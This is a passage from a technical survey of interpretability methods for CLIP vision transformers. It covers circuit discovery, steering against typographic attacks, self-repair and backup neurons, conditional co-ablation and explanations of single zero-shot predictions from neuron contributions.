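The per-image circuits also helped with the Waterbirds dataset, in which backgrounds mislead classifiers. Chen, Li and Peng built one circuit from pictures with water backgrounds and another from pictures with land backgrounds. Features shared by both circuits should represent the bird, so they ablated the features found in only one. Accuracy on water birds in front of land rose from 48 to 71 percent, while accuracy on land birds in front of land fell from 98 to 95 percent. Ablating the same number of random, highly active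 features instead lowered accuracy on water birds in front of land to 22 percent. This result is not zero-shot, because it used a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors.

Both kinds of circuit capture attention only indirectly, because the transcoder replaces the MLP blocks and leaves the attention heads unchanged. The global weight compares what one feature writes with what another reads, as if both were at the same position. But if a wheel feature on a patch excites a vehicle feature at the class token, an attention head must carry the signal there, and its value matrix changes the vector on the way. The global weight includes neither that matrix nor the attention weights. Gradients for a single image can pass through the heads, but the circuit doesn't show which ones. This is a serious gap for CLIP, where late attention heads supply most of what distinguishes one image from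 another.

### Connections between heads and MLP blocks

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) includes the heads directly. Its method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), represents a ViT as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge from $u$ to $v$ is what $u$ contributes to the input of $v$. Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can change this contribution without changing what $u$ sends to any other node.

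Vi-CD does this by activation patching, which replaces activations from one run of the model with those from another. The clean run uses a picture of the class, such as a zebra. The corrupted run uses the same picture after one program has cut out the zebra and another has filled the hole with plausible scenery. During patching, node $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_u\big[\,i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\,\big]$$

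Here $r_u$ is the output of node $u$, $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde x$ is the corrupted one. The indicator $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise.

The search begins with every edge in the circuit. Vi-CD switches one edge to its corrupted value and measures how much the target class's score changes (the logit difference). If the change is below a threshold, the edge keeps its corrupted value and the search moves to the next edge.

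For example, suppose an MLP block receives 2.0 from head A and 1.0 from head B on the clean picture, and 0.5 and 0.9 on the corrupted one. Switching off the edge from B lowers the total only from 3.0 to 2.9, so the method would probably remove that edge. Switching off the edge from A lowers the total to 1.5. Head B may still matter to the class through an edge to another block.

Vi-CD gives all the heads in a layer one shared input node to limit the number of edges. A ViT-B with 12 layers of 12 heads then has about 2,000 edges. Separate inputs for each head would add roughly 10,000 more.

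Because the background stays in place, edges that carry only background information have similar values in both runs and drop out of the circuit. This keeps the circuit focused on the object, but it could miss a background that CLIP uses to recognise the class.

### The edges that a class needs

Żukowska and colleagues applied Vi-CD to a supervised ViT-B and to an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, using 128 correctly classified images per class. They measured faithfulness as accuracy on the target class when only the circuit's edges carried clean values. The OpenCLIP results are zero-shot because, according to the description of the method, the classifier's weights are text vectors. However, a figure caption refers to a linear probe, which would be trained on labels.

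Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from the best competing method, which estimates the importance of edges with integrated gradients. In the supervised model, fewer than 10 percent of the edges (fewer than about 200) were enough for almost perfect accuracy. Vi-CD takes longer, however, because it has to patch every edge at least once.

Neither this test nor Wang and colleagues' test of pruned models shows whether a circuit would also predict its class for other pictures. As a partial check, Żukowska and colleagues merged the OpenCLIP circuits of two classes and report that the merged circuit could distinguish the classes without further training.

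Circuits for related classes shared more edges than circuits for unrelated ones. The Pembroke corgi circuit overlapped more with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit, and the revolver circuit was most similar to those for other guns. Overlap was measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. This score also depends on circuit size, since a circuit of 100 edges and one of 200 can't score above 0.5. The pruning threshold varied between classes, so differences in size may explain some of the pattern. Even repeated runs for the same class gave partly different circuits.

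Żukowska and colleagues also searched directly for circuits that distinguish two classes. Most of the edges in these circuits belonged to the separate circuits of both classes. Two classes can therefore use largely the same connections, and they must differ partly in the vectors those connections carry.

### Steering against typographic attacks

The same method can isolate the effect of a written word. For this, Żukowska and colleagues treated the picture with the word as the clean input and the picture without it as the corrupted one, so the circuit contains the edges that carry the attack. They then computed a direction $v$ for each component and position, the average difference between its normalised outputs with and without the word. When the model runs on a new picture, they subtract part of this direction from the component's output $h$:

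$$h_{\text{steered}}=h-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c)\,v,\qquad c=\frac{\langle h,v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The ReLU limits the change to outputs that point towards the attack direction. The averages over 13 attack words were, in percent:

| Placement of the word | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1 → 2.8 | 57.0 → 55.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 |
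| Many small texts | 39.4 → 1.6 | 57.1 → 55.7 | 34.7 → 49.1 |
| Along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 57.1 → 49.9 | 34.4 → 45.0 |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the strength that reduces attack success by 90 percent, so the size of that drop was partly fixed in advance. The experiment measures the resulting loss of clean accuracy, which is 1.2 to 1.4 points for text on the picture itself and 7.2 points for text along the border.

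In a control, steering along the same number of randomly chosen edges lowered accuracy about as much as steering along the circuit but reduced attack success far less. Steering along edges from outside the circuit sometimes increased attack success. Steering only in early layers also worked, which suggests that CLIP processes the written word along identifiable paths well before the last layers. However, the circuits were made for particular words, and a practical defence would have to work for words not chosen in advance.

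A second test measured how often CLIP wrongly matched captions with inserted weapon words to harmless pictures. Steering the image encoder along the circuits for three kinds of gun lowered this rate from 11.7 to about 5 percent, but steering along random edges also lowered it, to about 9 percent. Close to 40 percent of the improvement therefore did not depend on the choice of edges.

### Edges and interactions

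An edge shows that information passes from one part to another, but not how the receiving part combines it with its other inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three cases, which they name after logic gates. In the table, two edges, A and B, lead to the same node, and each carries either its clean or its corrupted value. The numbers are the node's effect on the score:

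| Type of gate | Both clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Neither clean | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

AND represents complete synergy, OR complete redundancy, and ADDER no interaction. A drawing of the full circuit would look the same in all three cases, with two arrows pointing to one node.

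Pruning can also make the circuit diagram misleading. With an AND or ADDER gate, corrupting either edge lowers the score, so a method like Vi-CD keeps both. With an OR gate, corrupting the first edge tested doesn't change the score, so the method removes it. The method then keeps the second edge because it is the only source left. The finished circuit shows one edge where the model has two, and the order of testing determines which one is kept.

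Chen, Yang and colleagues recover the missing edge by also searching in the opposite direction, starting from the corrupted run and restoring one clean value at a time. Restoring either edge of an OR gate brings back the effect, but restoring only one edge of an AND gate does nothing. Edges found only by corrupting therefore belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need comparable thresholds; otherwise some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. In language models, OR gates usually joined alternative paths for the same function, and AND gates joined different functions that were both necessary. Vi-CD searches only by corrupting edges, so its circuits for CLIP don't show which kind of gate a node is.

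Feature circuits have a similar weakness, because a gradient-based score can miss both inputs of an OR gate. On the clean picture, a small change to one input barely affects the output. The residual replacement model also leaves out a term for higher-order interactions between features, which *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* suggests adding in future work.

Even when several features combine into a new one, they may simply add. In a supervised ViT's circuit for a Granny Smith apple, two layer 3 features had links of similar strength to one layer 4 feature. Their directions had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the layer 4 feature's direction, and their combined direction had a similarity of 0.62. This fits addition, but only a second difference could rule out an interaction.

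A circuit of heads and blocks also doesn't identify the neurons that carry the signal. An edge from an MLP block combines the output of 3,072 neurons at every position. Żukowska and colleagues leave the question of which neurons matter to future work. If the edge leads to an attention layer, the shared input node also makes it impossible to tell whether the signal changes the attention weights or the values, and in which head.

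The block's output is a sum of its neurons' contributions, so researchers could patch an edge one neuron at a time. They would switch that neuron's contribution to its corrupted value on that edge and leave everything else clean. This would take 3,072 runs per edge, or about 600,000 for a circuit with 200 edges that all start at MLP blocks. To detect interactions, they would also have to switch neurons in pairs, and each edge has about 4.7 million pairs.

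## Backup neurons and the effect of removing several parts at once

When a researcher removes one of two redundant neurons, the other can compensate in two ways. It may already have been doing the same work, so its unchanged output is enough. Or the removal may change its input, and therefore its output. Researchers call this change self-repair, and a part that takes over the work is a backup. Only parts that come after the removed neuron can change in this way.

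### Removing layer 9 of ViT-B/32

The main evidence for self-repair in CLIP comes from Gandelsman and colleagues, who compared two ways of removing the neurons' effects in layer 9 of ViT-B/32. Accuracy fell to 52.3 percent when they averaged the neurons' activations and let the later layers respond, but to 29.6 percent when they averaged only the second-order effects in the final sum.

The first intervention cuts every route from these neurons to the output but does less damage. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair in the later layers.

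That is plausible, but a network without any backups could produce the same gap. Suppose the layer adds 1.0 to a margin through the values of later heads (its second-order effects) and subtracts 0.4 by exciting later neurons that raise the other class's score. Removing only the second-order effects lowers the margin by 1.0, while removing the neurons lowers it by 0.6. This gap appears even though no other part compensates for the removal, and it could appear even if the neurons' effects were perfectly additive.

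Averaging a second-order effect fixes the attention weights along with the activations, and layer normalisation keeps its original scale. When only the activations are averaged, the heads still weight them differently for each image, so some variation remains. Layer normalisation also adjusts to the missing neurons and can enlarge everything else at a position.

The comparison also does not test whether neurons in the same layer compensate for each other's removal, because all of them are removed at once.

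### Backups and reduced opposition

The best-documented cases of self-repair come from language models, where researchers have tracked how individual parts respond when others are removed. In a standard example, GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output.

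*Copy Suppression* (2023) compares each later head's contribution before and after removing the name movers. Two heads that normally lower the scores of copied names account for 39 percent of the self-repair. Without the name movers, there is less copying for these heads to suppress, so they lower the correct name's score less. Backup heads also contribute to the self-repair, but by a different mechanism.

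MLP neurons can respond in a similar way. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes "anti-erasure", in which neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output stop doing so when the head is missing. The experiment removed one head from Llama-7B and measured the change in each final-layer neuron's direct effect. The neurons ranked from about 2,000th to 9,000th by size of change accounted for less than 15 percent of the total. A minority of neurons therefore produced most of the response, but roughly 40 percent of the layer changed, so other mechanisms may spread small changes over many neurons.

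An ablation can look less harmful because a true backup supplies the missing evidence or because an opposing neuron stops subtracting from the evidence. These effects call for different explanations of a prediction, but the layer 9 accuracies don't distinguish them. Researchers could tell them apart in CLIP by recording each later neuron's and head's contribution to the margin before and after the ablation. A positive contribution that grows would suggest a backup, and a negative one that shrinks toward zero would suggest reduced opposition.

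### How well additive predictions hold

Another way to study joint effects is to remove many parts at once and check whether a sum of separate effects predicts the result. Shah and colleagues did this in 2024 with COAR, which fits an additive formula to the margins that remain after random removals:

$$\hat m(R)=b+\sum_{i\notin R}w_i$$

Here $R$ is the group removed, $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the weight of component $i$. The margin is that of the correct class over its strongest rival. For two supervised classifiers, the average correlations between predicted and actual margins after new random removals were:

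| Model and dataset | Components | Runs per image | Share removed in the test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 12.5% | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 15% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The ResNet-18 weights were fitted to runs with 10 percent of the components removed, so the next two rows test them on larger removals. Shah and colleagues take the decline as a sign that a linear formula may be too simple, and suggest trying decision trees or other non-linear models.

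A correlation of 0.74 means the formula accounts for about 55 percent of the variance in the margin across random removals, and a correlation of 0.65 means it accounts for about 42 percent. Some of the remaining variance is estimation error. But Shah and colleagues found that using two to five times fewer runs made the predictions only slightly worse, which hints that a shortage of runs does not explain all of it.

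Their defence of CLIP against typographic attacks used the same kind of weights. The data were 180 pictures of household objects, with and without added words such as "taxi" and "EU". Accuracy was 95 percent on the clean pictures but about half that on the attacked ones. From 15 pairs of clean and attacked pictures, they calculated how much each component's weight differed between the two kinds:

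$$\tau_i=\frac{\mu_i(\text{attacked})-\mu_i(\text{clean})}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the component's average weight over a set of pictures. A strongly negative $\tau_i$ means the component hurts the correct class mainly when a word is present. Shah and colleagues set to zero the 300 components with the lowest $\tau_i$, about 0.4 percent of the total.

The 300 components were chosen using pictures with words added by computer, but removing them also raised accuracy on photographs of real written words, from 54 to 86 percent. Accuracy on clean pictures did not fall. Additive weights can therefore identify a group of components that is useful to remove together. The result doesn't show that the 300 effects add up, because the test measured accuracy after the edit and did not compare predicted margins with actual ones. Many of the components were also parts of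 attention blocks rather than neurons.

### Why random removals can miss a strong interaction

Suppose neurons A and B are perfect substitutes. Removing either one has no effect, but removing both lowers the margin by 1.4. If each run removes 5 percent of the neurons at random, B is also removed in about one in 20 of the runs that remove A. The regression therefore gives A a weight of about 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07, and B the same. It predicts that removing both will lower the margin by 0.14, a tenth of the true drop.

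This large error barely affects the overall fit, because A and B are missing together in only one run in 400. If all other effects were additive and gave the margin a standard deviation of 1 across runs, the correlation would still be 0.998. A correlation of 0.65 could reflect about 300 such pairs, if interactions of this kind caused all the remaining error.

Interactions within larger groups are even harder to detect. Three particular neurons are all removed in one run in 8,000, or about 25 times in 200,000 runs, and a group of 11 would practically never be removed together. A good linear fit therefore limits the total amount of interaction under typical random removals, but it gives almost no information about any one small group.

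GPT-2 small contains such a group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports how far the margin between the right and the wrong name fell from its original 2.57 when different heads were removed:

| Heads removed | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers alone seems to do almost no damage, but removing them with their backups does nearly twice the damage that the single effects predict. Treating the two sets as two components gives a second difference of 2.57 − 2.27 − 2.29 + 1.27 = −0.72, which indicates clear redundancy. In the same model, the effects of removing random sets of the same size were roughly additive.

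Removing the name movers raised the eight backups' total direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. It raised the total for the other 133 heads by about as much, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the known backups account for only about half of the heads' response. Reduced opposition probably explains part of the rest, since the other 133 include the heads identified in *Copy Suppression*.

### Searching for backups with conditional co-ablation

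Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, is a method for finding backups without testing every combination. The researcher first chooses a primary set $S$, such as the name movers. For every other component $u$, the method compares the effect of removing $u$ from the damaged model with the effect of removing it from the intact one:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal E\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

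Each $z$ is the model's list of output scores after removing the components in its subscript. $\mathcal E$ is the average squared change in those scores, with each answer weighted by its probability under the intact model. The components whose effects grow most are the best candidates for backups.

A simple case has one score and uses an ordinary square. If removing B lowers the score by 0.1 when A is present and by 1.2 when A is gone, B's value is 1.2² − 0.1² = 1.43. An irrelevant neuron has a value of 0, and so does an important neuron whose effect is the same with or without A.

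*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no measurement of single components in the intact model can always tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because both can have the same activation, a gradient of zero and no effect when removed. It also proves that if $S$ has one member, the change in $u$'s effect before squaring is the second difference with its sign reversed. If $S$ has several members, the change is the sum of all the interactions that link $u$ to members of $S$, including those among three or more components. The method measures this sum directly, but it can't show which member $u$ backs up, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

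On the name task, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for single removals. Four of the eight known backups were among its top eight. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage lowered the 94 percent figure to about 40 percent, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. Holding layer normalisation at its original scale raised the figure from 94 to 98 percent, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

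The researchers also tested whether the selected heads repair the output. They removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, so these heads could not react to the removal. The margin fell by another 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random heads, where the results varied widely.

The method was much less precise in broader tests. The researchers compared the scores with measured repair for four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, each with three forms of input. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. A high score is therefore a reason to test a component further, but it doesn't prove that the component is a backup.

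### What a CLIP version would require

To use this method on CLIP, researchers would first choose a primary set of neurons. For a picture of a sports car, these could be the neurons in layers 8 and 9 with the largest second-order effects on the margin between "sports car" and its closest rival. The researchers would replace these neurons' activations with averages, then measure how much the effect of each remaining neuron grows. The score could be the margin, with the length of the image vector held fixed.

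Two runs for each remaining neuron in a ViT-B/32 would take about 74,000 runs per image, or about two hours for 100 images at 1,000 runs per second. This is feasible because each neuron is tested only for interaction with one chosen set, rather than testing all 679 million pairs. Register neurons would need separate treatment because averaging them removes an attention sink.

Removing one neuron can increase another's effect without changing its activation, so a larger effect wouldn't by itself show that the second neuron responded to the removal. Suppose two layer 9 neurons excite the same layer 10 neuron, whose output levels off once either is active. Removing one makes the other more important, even though the two are in the same layer and neither can affect the other's activation. Holding later neurons at their original activations would identify those that do respond. Doing this to a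 neuron in layer 9 or earlier would change nothing, because the removal doesn't affect its activation.

CLIP also has no list of known backups to check the ranking against, so researchers would have to remove the primary set and the highest-ranked neurons together and compare the drop in performance with the drops from removing each group alone. They would also have to repeat the test with other primary sets whose removal does equal damage. The language-model work mainly tested the method on attention heads and only checked that the calculation runs on 96 groups of MLP neurons, so it is unknown how well the method finds single backup neurons.

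### Different circuits for the same class

Repeated circuit searches provide indirect evidence about backups in a CLIP-style model. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD, which prunes edges that barely affect a class score, 20 times per class with a different sample of 128 images each time. Circuits for the same class had Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. At those values, two circuits of 100 edges each would share 75 to 89 edges.

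Żukowska and colleagues interpret the differences as real redundancy, with several overlapping sets of connections that can each support the same prediction.

An unstable search could produce the same variation. If an edge's effect is close to the pruning threshold, the search will keep it in some samples and prune it in others, even if nothing in the model can replace it. Each decision also changes the network in which the search tests the next edge, so small differences can accumulate. Żukowska and colleagues acknowledge this source of randomness. They also found that the circuits became steadily more alike as the number of images rose from 8 to 128, as one would expect if sampling noise caused much of the variation.

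The search is partly consistent, since 34.5 percent of edges appeared in at least 90 percent of the runs for the same class. Redundancy alone would not make the circuits differ between runs, because with a fixed testing order the search would always keep the same one of two interchangeable edges. Something else must also vary, so noise and redundancy may both contribute.

The 20 circuits per class could help distinguish between the explanations. If two edges are interchangeable, nearly every circuit should contain at least one of them, but few should contain both. Edges that are merely close to the threshold should not show this pattern. Żukowska and colleagues report how often single edges recur, but not which edges replace each other. Researchers could look for pairs with this pattern and then corrupt both edges in the full model. If the edges are substitutes, the class score should fall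 far more than the sum of the drops from corrupting each edge alone.

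## Explaining a single zero-shot prediction from its neurons

Backups make it hard to predict what removing a neuron would do. But for any one image, the intact network has a single set of activations and attention weights. By holding these fixed, researchers can calculate how much each neuron contributed to CLIP's choice between two classes.

### Splitting the margin

The calculation starts with the difference between the two class vectors, $d=u_a-u_b$. Each neuron's second-order effect is roughly a strength $x_n(I)$ times its fixed direction $r_n$, plus an average. For the image vector $v$, the margin is then

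$$m(I)\approx\frac{1}{\|v\|}\Big(\sum_n x_n(I)\,\langle r_n,d\rangle+c(I)\Big)$$

The dot product $\langle r_n,d\rangle$ measures how far one unit of the neuron's effect moves the image towards class $a$ and away from class $b$. Multiplying it by the strength gives the neuron's contribution on this image. The term $c(I)$ contains everything else, including the neurons' average effects, their direct effects, and any part of the heads' output that doesn't come from neurons.

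Gandelsman and colleagues define the strength as the length of a projection, which is never negative. An explanation needs a signed number, because effects above and below the neuron's average push the prediction opposite ways. Using the full effect $\phi_n(I)$ instead of the approximation avoids this problem, and the direction is then needed only to describe the neuron in words.

Nobody has reported how large $c(I)$ usually is. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced second-order effects one layer at a time, so their results don't show how much of a margin remains unexplained when the sum covers the neurons of every layer.

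### An example with four neurons

The photograph of a dog in the earlier example has the image vector (3, 4). The text vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (1, 0) for "piggy bank", and a third class, "deer", has the vector (0, 1). Suppose that four neurons and a remainder of (−5, −3) add up to the image vector. Before division by its length, the contributions to the two margins are:

| Component | Direction | Strength | Dog over piggy bank | Dog over deer |
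|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | (0, 1) | 2 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Neuron B | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Neuron C | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Neuron D | (1, 0) | 2.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Everything else | | | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Total | | | +1.8 | +0.8 |

For neuron A, the dot product of (0, 1) with the difference between "dog" and "piggy bank", (−0.2, 0.6), is 0.6. Multiplying by the strength of 2 gives 1.2.

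No single neuron determines whether the model predicts "dog" or "piggy bank". Removing only A, B or C leaves "dog" ahead by at least 0.6, but removing any two of them makes "piggy bank" win. The neurons' contributions add up, and the predicted class changes only when their total crosses zero. Researchers who looked only at the predicted class might wrongly conclude that these neurons are backups for each other.

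Neuron B writes exactly in the direction of "dog" and has by far the largest strength, yet A contributes more to this margin. B adds 5.0 to the unscaled score of "dog" but also 4.0 to that of "piggy bank", so it widens the gap between these scores by only 1.0. A neuron whose description names the winning class may therefore do little to separate that class from a particular rival.

### Length and the choice of rival

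Dividing by the image vector's length, 5, turns the total of 1.8 into the margin of 0.36. This division never changes which class wins, but it affects CLIP's confidence. Suppose two pictures have a margin of 0.2 before division, and their vectors have lengths of 5 and 10. Their final margins are 0.04 and 0.02, and at CLIP's maximum scale of 100 the odds are about 55 to one and 7 to one. A neuron can produce such a difference by writing in a direction unrelated to either class.

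The image vector's length can also make a removal experiment misleading. Removing neuron B lowers the unscaled margin over "piggy bank" from 1.8 to 0.8. But it also shrinks the image vector to (−1, 1), whose length is 1.41, so the actual margin rises from 0.36 to 0.57. B would appear to have worked against "dog". In a space with hundreds of dimensions, removing one neuron rarely changes the length this much, but removing a whole group might.

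The explanation also depends on the rival class. Neuron A gives "dog" its strongest support against "piggy bank" but counts against it when the rival is "deer", and neuron D does the reverse. Removing either B or D alone is enough to make "deer" win.

An ImageNet prediction can be compared with any of 999 other classes. The second most likely class is a natural choice for explaining why CLIP did not predict it instead. The predicted class can also be compared with the average of all classes, as the residual replacement model does, but this can hide opposing effects. For example, A's contribution averages only +0.2 over the two rival classes, although A matters in both comparisons.

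### Testing neuron descriptions on new pictures

If neurons' directions and descriptions are accurate, they should predict which objects in a picture will push CLIP towards a wrong class. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this with the generated pictures described earlier, such as dogs that CLIP should mistake for deer. To score each word, they multiplied its weight in a neuron's description by the dot product of the neuron's direction with the class difference, then summed the results over the selected neurons. This resembles the way the margin is split above, except that the word's weight replaces the neuron's strength because no picture exists yet.

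Each run produced 100 pictures, and CLIP had to choose between two classes. Gandelsman and colleagues removed pictures by hand if they contained the wrong class or lacked the right one, since CLIP's choice of the wrong class might then have been reasonable. They compared their method with three baselines: randomly chosen neurons, neuron descriptions based on indirect effects, and words whose text vectors best matched the class difference, chosen without using neurons. The table shows how many pictures out of 100 CLIP misclassified, averaged over three runs. The arrow points from the class shown to the class that CLIP was meant to choose:

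| Task | Second-order effects | Indirect effects | Similar words | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

This is the strongest evidence that the descriptions capture something about CLIP's decisions, because it comes from pictures that weren't used to produce them. The comparison with similar words is especially useful because it tests whether the text vectors alone reveal which objects mislead CLIP. If they did, that baseline should have done as well as the second-order method, which uses the neurons, but averaged over the five tasks it fooled CLIP about 2 times in 100, compared with about 10.

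The advantage is clearer in some tasks than in others. For birds and frogs, the standard deviations over the three runs were 4.5 for the second-order method and 2.9 for similar words, so the difference between 8.0 and 5.0 could be chance. For dogs and deer, the standard deviation of the second-order method was only 0.5.

In four of the five tasks, at least 92 of 100 attempts failed. These failures don't refute an additive account of the neurons, because the test records only whether the class changed. Suppose "dog" beats "deer" by 0.05 in an ordinary picture and the added objects reduce the margin by 0.04. The attempt counts as a failure even though the descriptions predicted the right direction. Successes don't show that the effects add either, since a misleading pair of objects might work only in combination.

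Recording the margins would be more informative. Researchers could add two objects to pictures of a dog and compute the second difference of the margins. If this difference were close to zero across many pairs of objects, researchers could predict an image's margin by adding up the effects of its objects. A large difference would show that the objects interact, but not which neurons are responsible.

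### Activation size and importance

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to list the most active neurons. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption behind this method, that a larger activation means the neuron's concept matters more to the model. They point out that even a negative activation can support a class.

An alternative is to train a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's image-text space. Training brings each image's mapped activations close to both the image's own vector and the text vector of the class the model predicted. Applying the map to a single unit then gives a vector that researchers can compare with the text vector of any class name.

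To test the method on CLIP's ViT-B/16, Shi and colleagues chose five units in layer 10 for each ImageNet class and either doubled them or set them to zero. If the units support the class, doubling them should raise accuracy and removing them should lower it. They tried this with single coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons, and with the features of a sparse autoencoder. From a starting accuracy of 61.12 percent, the changes in percentage points were:

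| Units and how they were chosen | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates with the largest activations | −8.05 | −23.30 |
| Coordinates chosen by MICLIP | +1.10 | −1.50 |
| Features with the largest activations | +0.43 | −15.94 |
| Features chosen by MICLIP | +5.88 | −17.70 |

The most active coordinates matter, since removing them does by far the most harm in the first two rows. But doubling them also does harm, so they don't specifically support the class. Some may be large for every image, in which case changing them would disrupt the whole residual stream. A large activation can therefore indicate that a unit matters to the model in general without showing which class it favours.

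MICLIP's coordinates behave as expected, but their effects are small. Features have larger effects, which suggests that single coordinates are poor units for explaining a class. Shi and colleagues did not test MLP neurons on CLIP, and these could behave differently from both coordinates and features.

Choosing labels for units by activation size works well in the last layer of a network. In two supervised classifiers, where each last-layer unit stands for one known class, this method identified 99.4 percent of the classes correctly.

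Shi and colleagues also used their map to follow a single mistake through CLIP's layers, in which the model classified a sea anemone as a feather boa. They compared each layer's activations with the two class names and found the layer where "feather boa" overtook "sea anemone". This indicates where to look for the neurons responsible. But the map is based on correlations between activations, images and predictions, so confirming that the mistake begins at that layer would require an intervention there.

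### Shared neurons and binding

Polysemantic neurons make a prediction harder to explain because one neuron's contribution can stand for several things. They might also cause errors in binding, which is matching attributes to the right objects. If the same neuron responds to both red things and squares, CLIP might have trouble distinguishing a red square from a square next to some other red object.

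In the workshop paper *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for this connection in CLIP's ViT-L/14. They made 500 simple images, each with one to five objects, using 16 attributes (five shapes, six colours and five positions). Their units are coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, not neurons as defined earlier. For each unit, they took the 30 images that activated it most and calculated $a_f$, each attribute's share of all the attributes in those images. They then selected the 1,000 units with the strongest attribute preferences.

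One unit in block 16 responded to both squares and circles, and to pink and red. To test whether such sharing matters, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues gave every pair of attributes a score intended to measure how much they share units. Pairs with higher scores tended to lie closer together among CLIP's image vectors, and the vectors for those attributes were more often nearest to the wrong attribute's average. The researchers describe the correlation as weak and acknowledge that they have not shown a direct causal link.

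The score itself is a more serious problem. Because each unit's shares sum to 1, their formula reduces to

$$S(f_1,f_2)=\sum_i\big(a^{(i)}_{f_1}+a^{(i)}_{f_2}\big)$$

Suppose one unit responds only to red and another only to squares. The score for red and square is 1 + 1 = 2. If both units instead respond equally to red and squares, the score is again 2, so the score can't distinguish separate units from shared ones. Multiplying the two shares within each unit and adding the products would give 0 in the separate case and 0.5 in the shared one.

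The outcome measures are also poor tests of binding. They show how well CLIP separates "red" from "square", but not whether it identifies which object is red. The paper's most direct example of a binding failure is a heatmap for the prompt "a green square". The image contained a red square and a green circle, and the heatmap highlighted both.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) provide evidence in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* that the image vector does contain binding information. They trained linear classifiers to read the colour of a given object from CLIP's vectors for scenes with two objects. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple rendered shapes, the classifiers were 96 percent accurate on combinations of object and colour that were absent from their training data. For comparison, they trained an encoder only to detect which attributes were present,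 and the same test on its vectors reached 66 percent.

Yet CLIP itself could barely use this information. Its accuracy on CLEVR was 56 percent, close to guessing, when it had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a linear transformation of the text vectors and left the image encoder unchanged. This substantially improved binding on several benchmarks, which suggests that the main weakness is in how image and text vectors match up.

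The margin formula shows how this can happen. Neurons may contribute information about which object is red, but if their directions are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the two captions' vectors, the dot product is close to zero and the information doesn't affect the choice. An explanation based on the margin would correctly leave these neurons out, but their absence wouldn't mean CLIP had failed to detect the combination.

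Other mistakes also come from the text side. *From What to How* (2025) traces CLIP's outputs to internal components and reports over 220 failure cases of four kinds: ambiguous names such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and misleading visual associations. If the vector for "crane" lies between those for the bird and the machine, neurons for both will contribute to the class, and the resulting error comes from the name rather than the neurons.

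### Explanations made of concepts

A list of neurons is hard to read even when it is accurate, so some methods explain a prediction with phrases such as "red feathers" instead. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, introduce EZPC, which compares an image and a class by how well each matches thousands of concepts. If $\hat v$ is the image vector scaled to length 1 and $a_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, the score for class $k$ is

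$$s_k=\sum_j\langle\hat v,a_j\rangle\,\langle u_k,a_j\rangle=\hat v^\top AA^\top u_k$$

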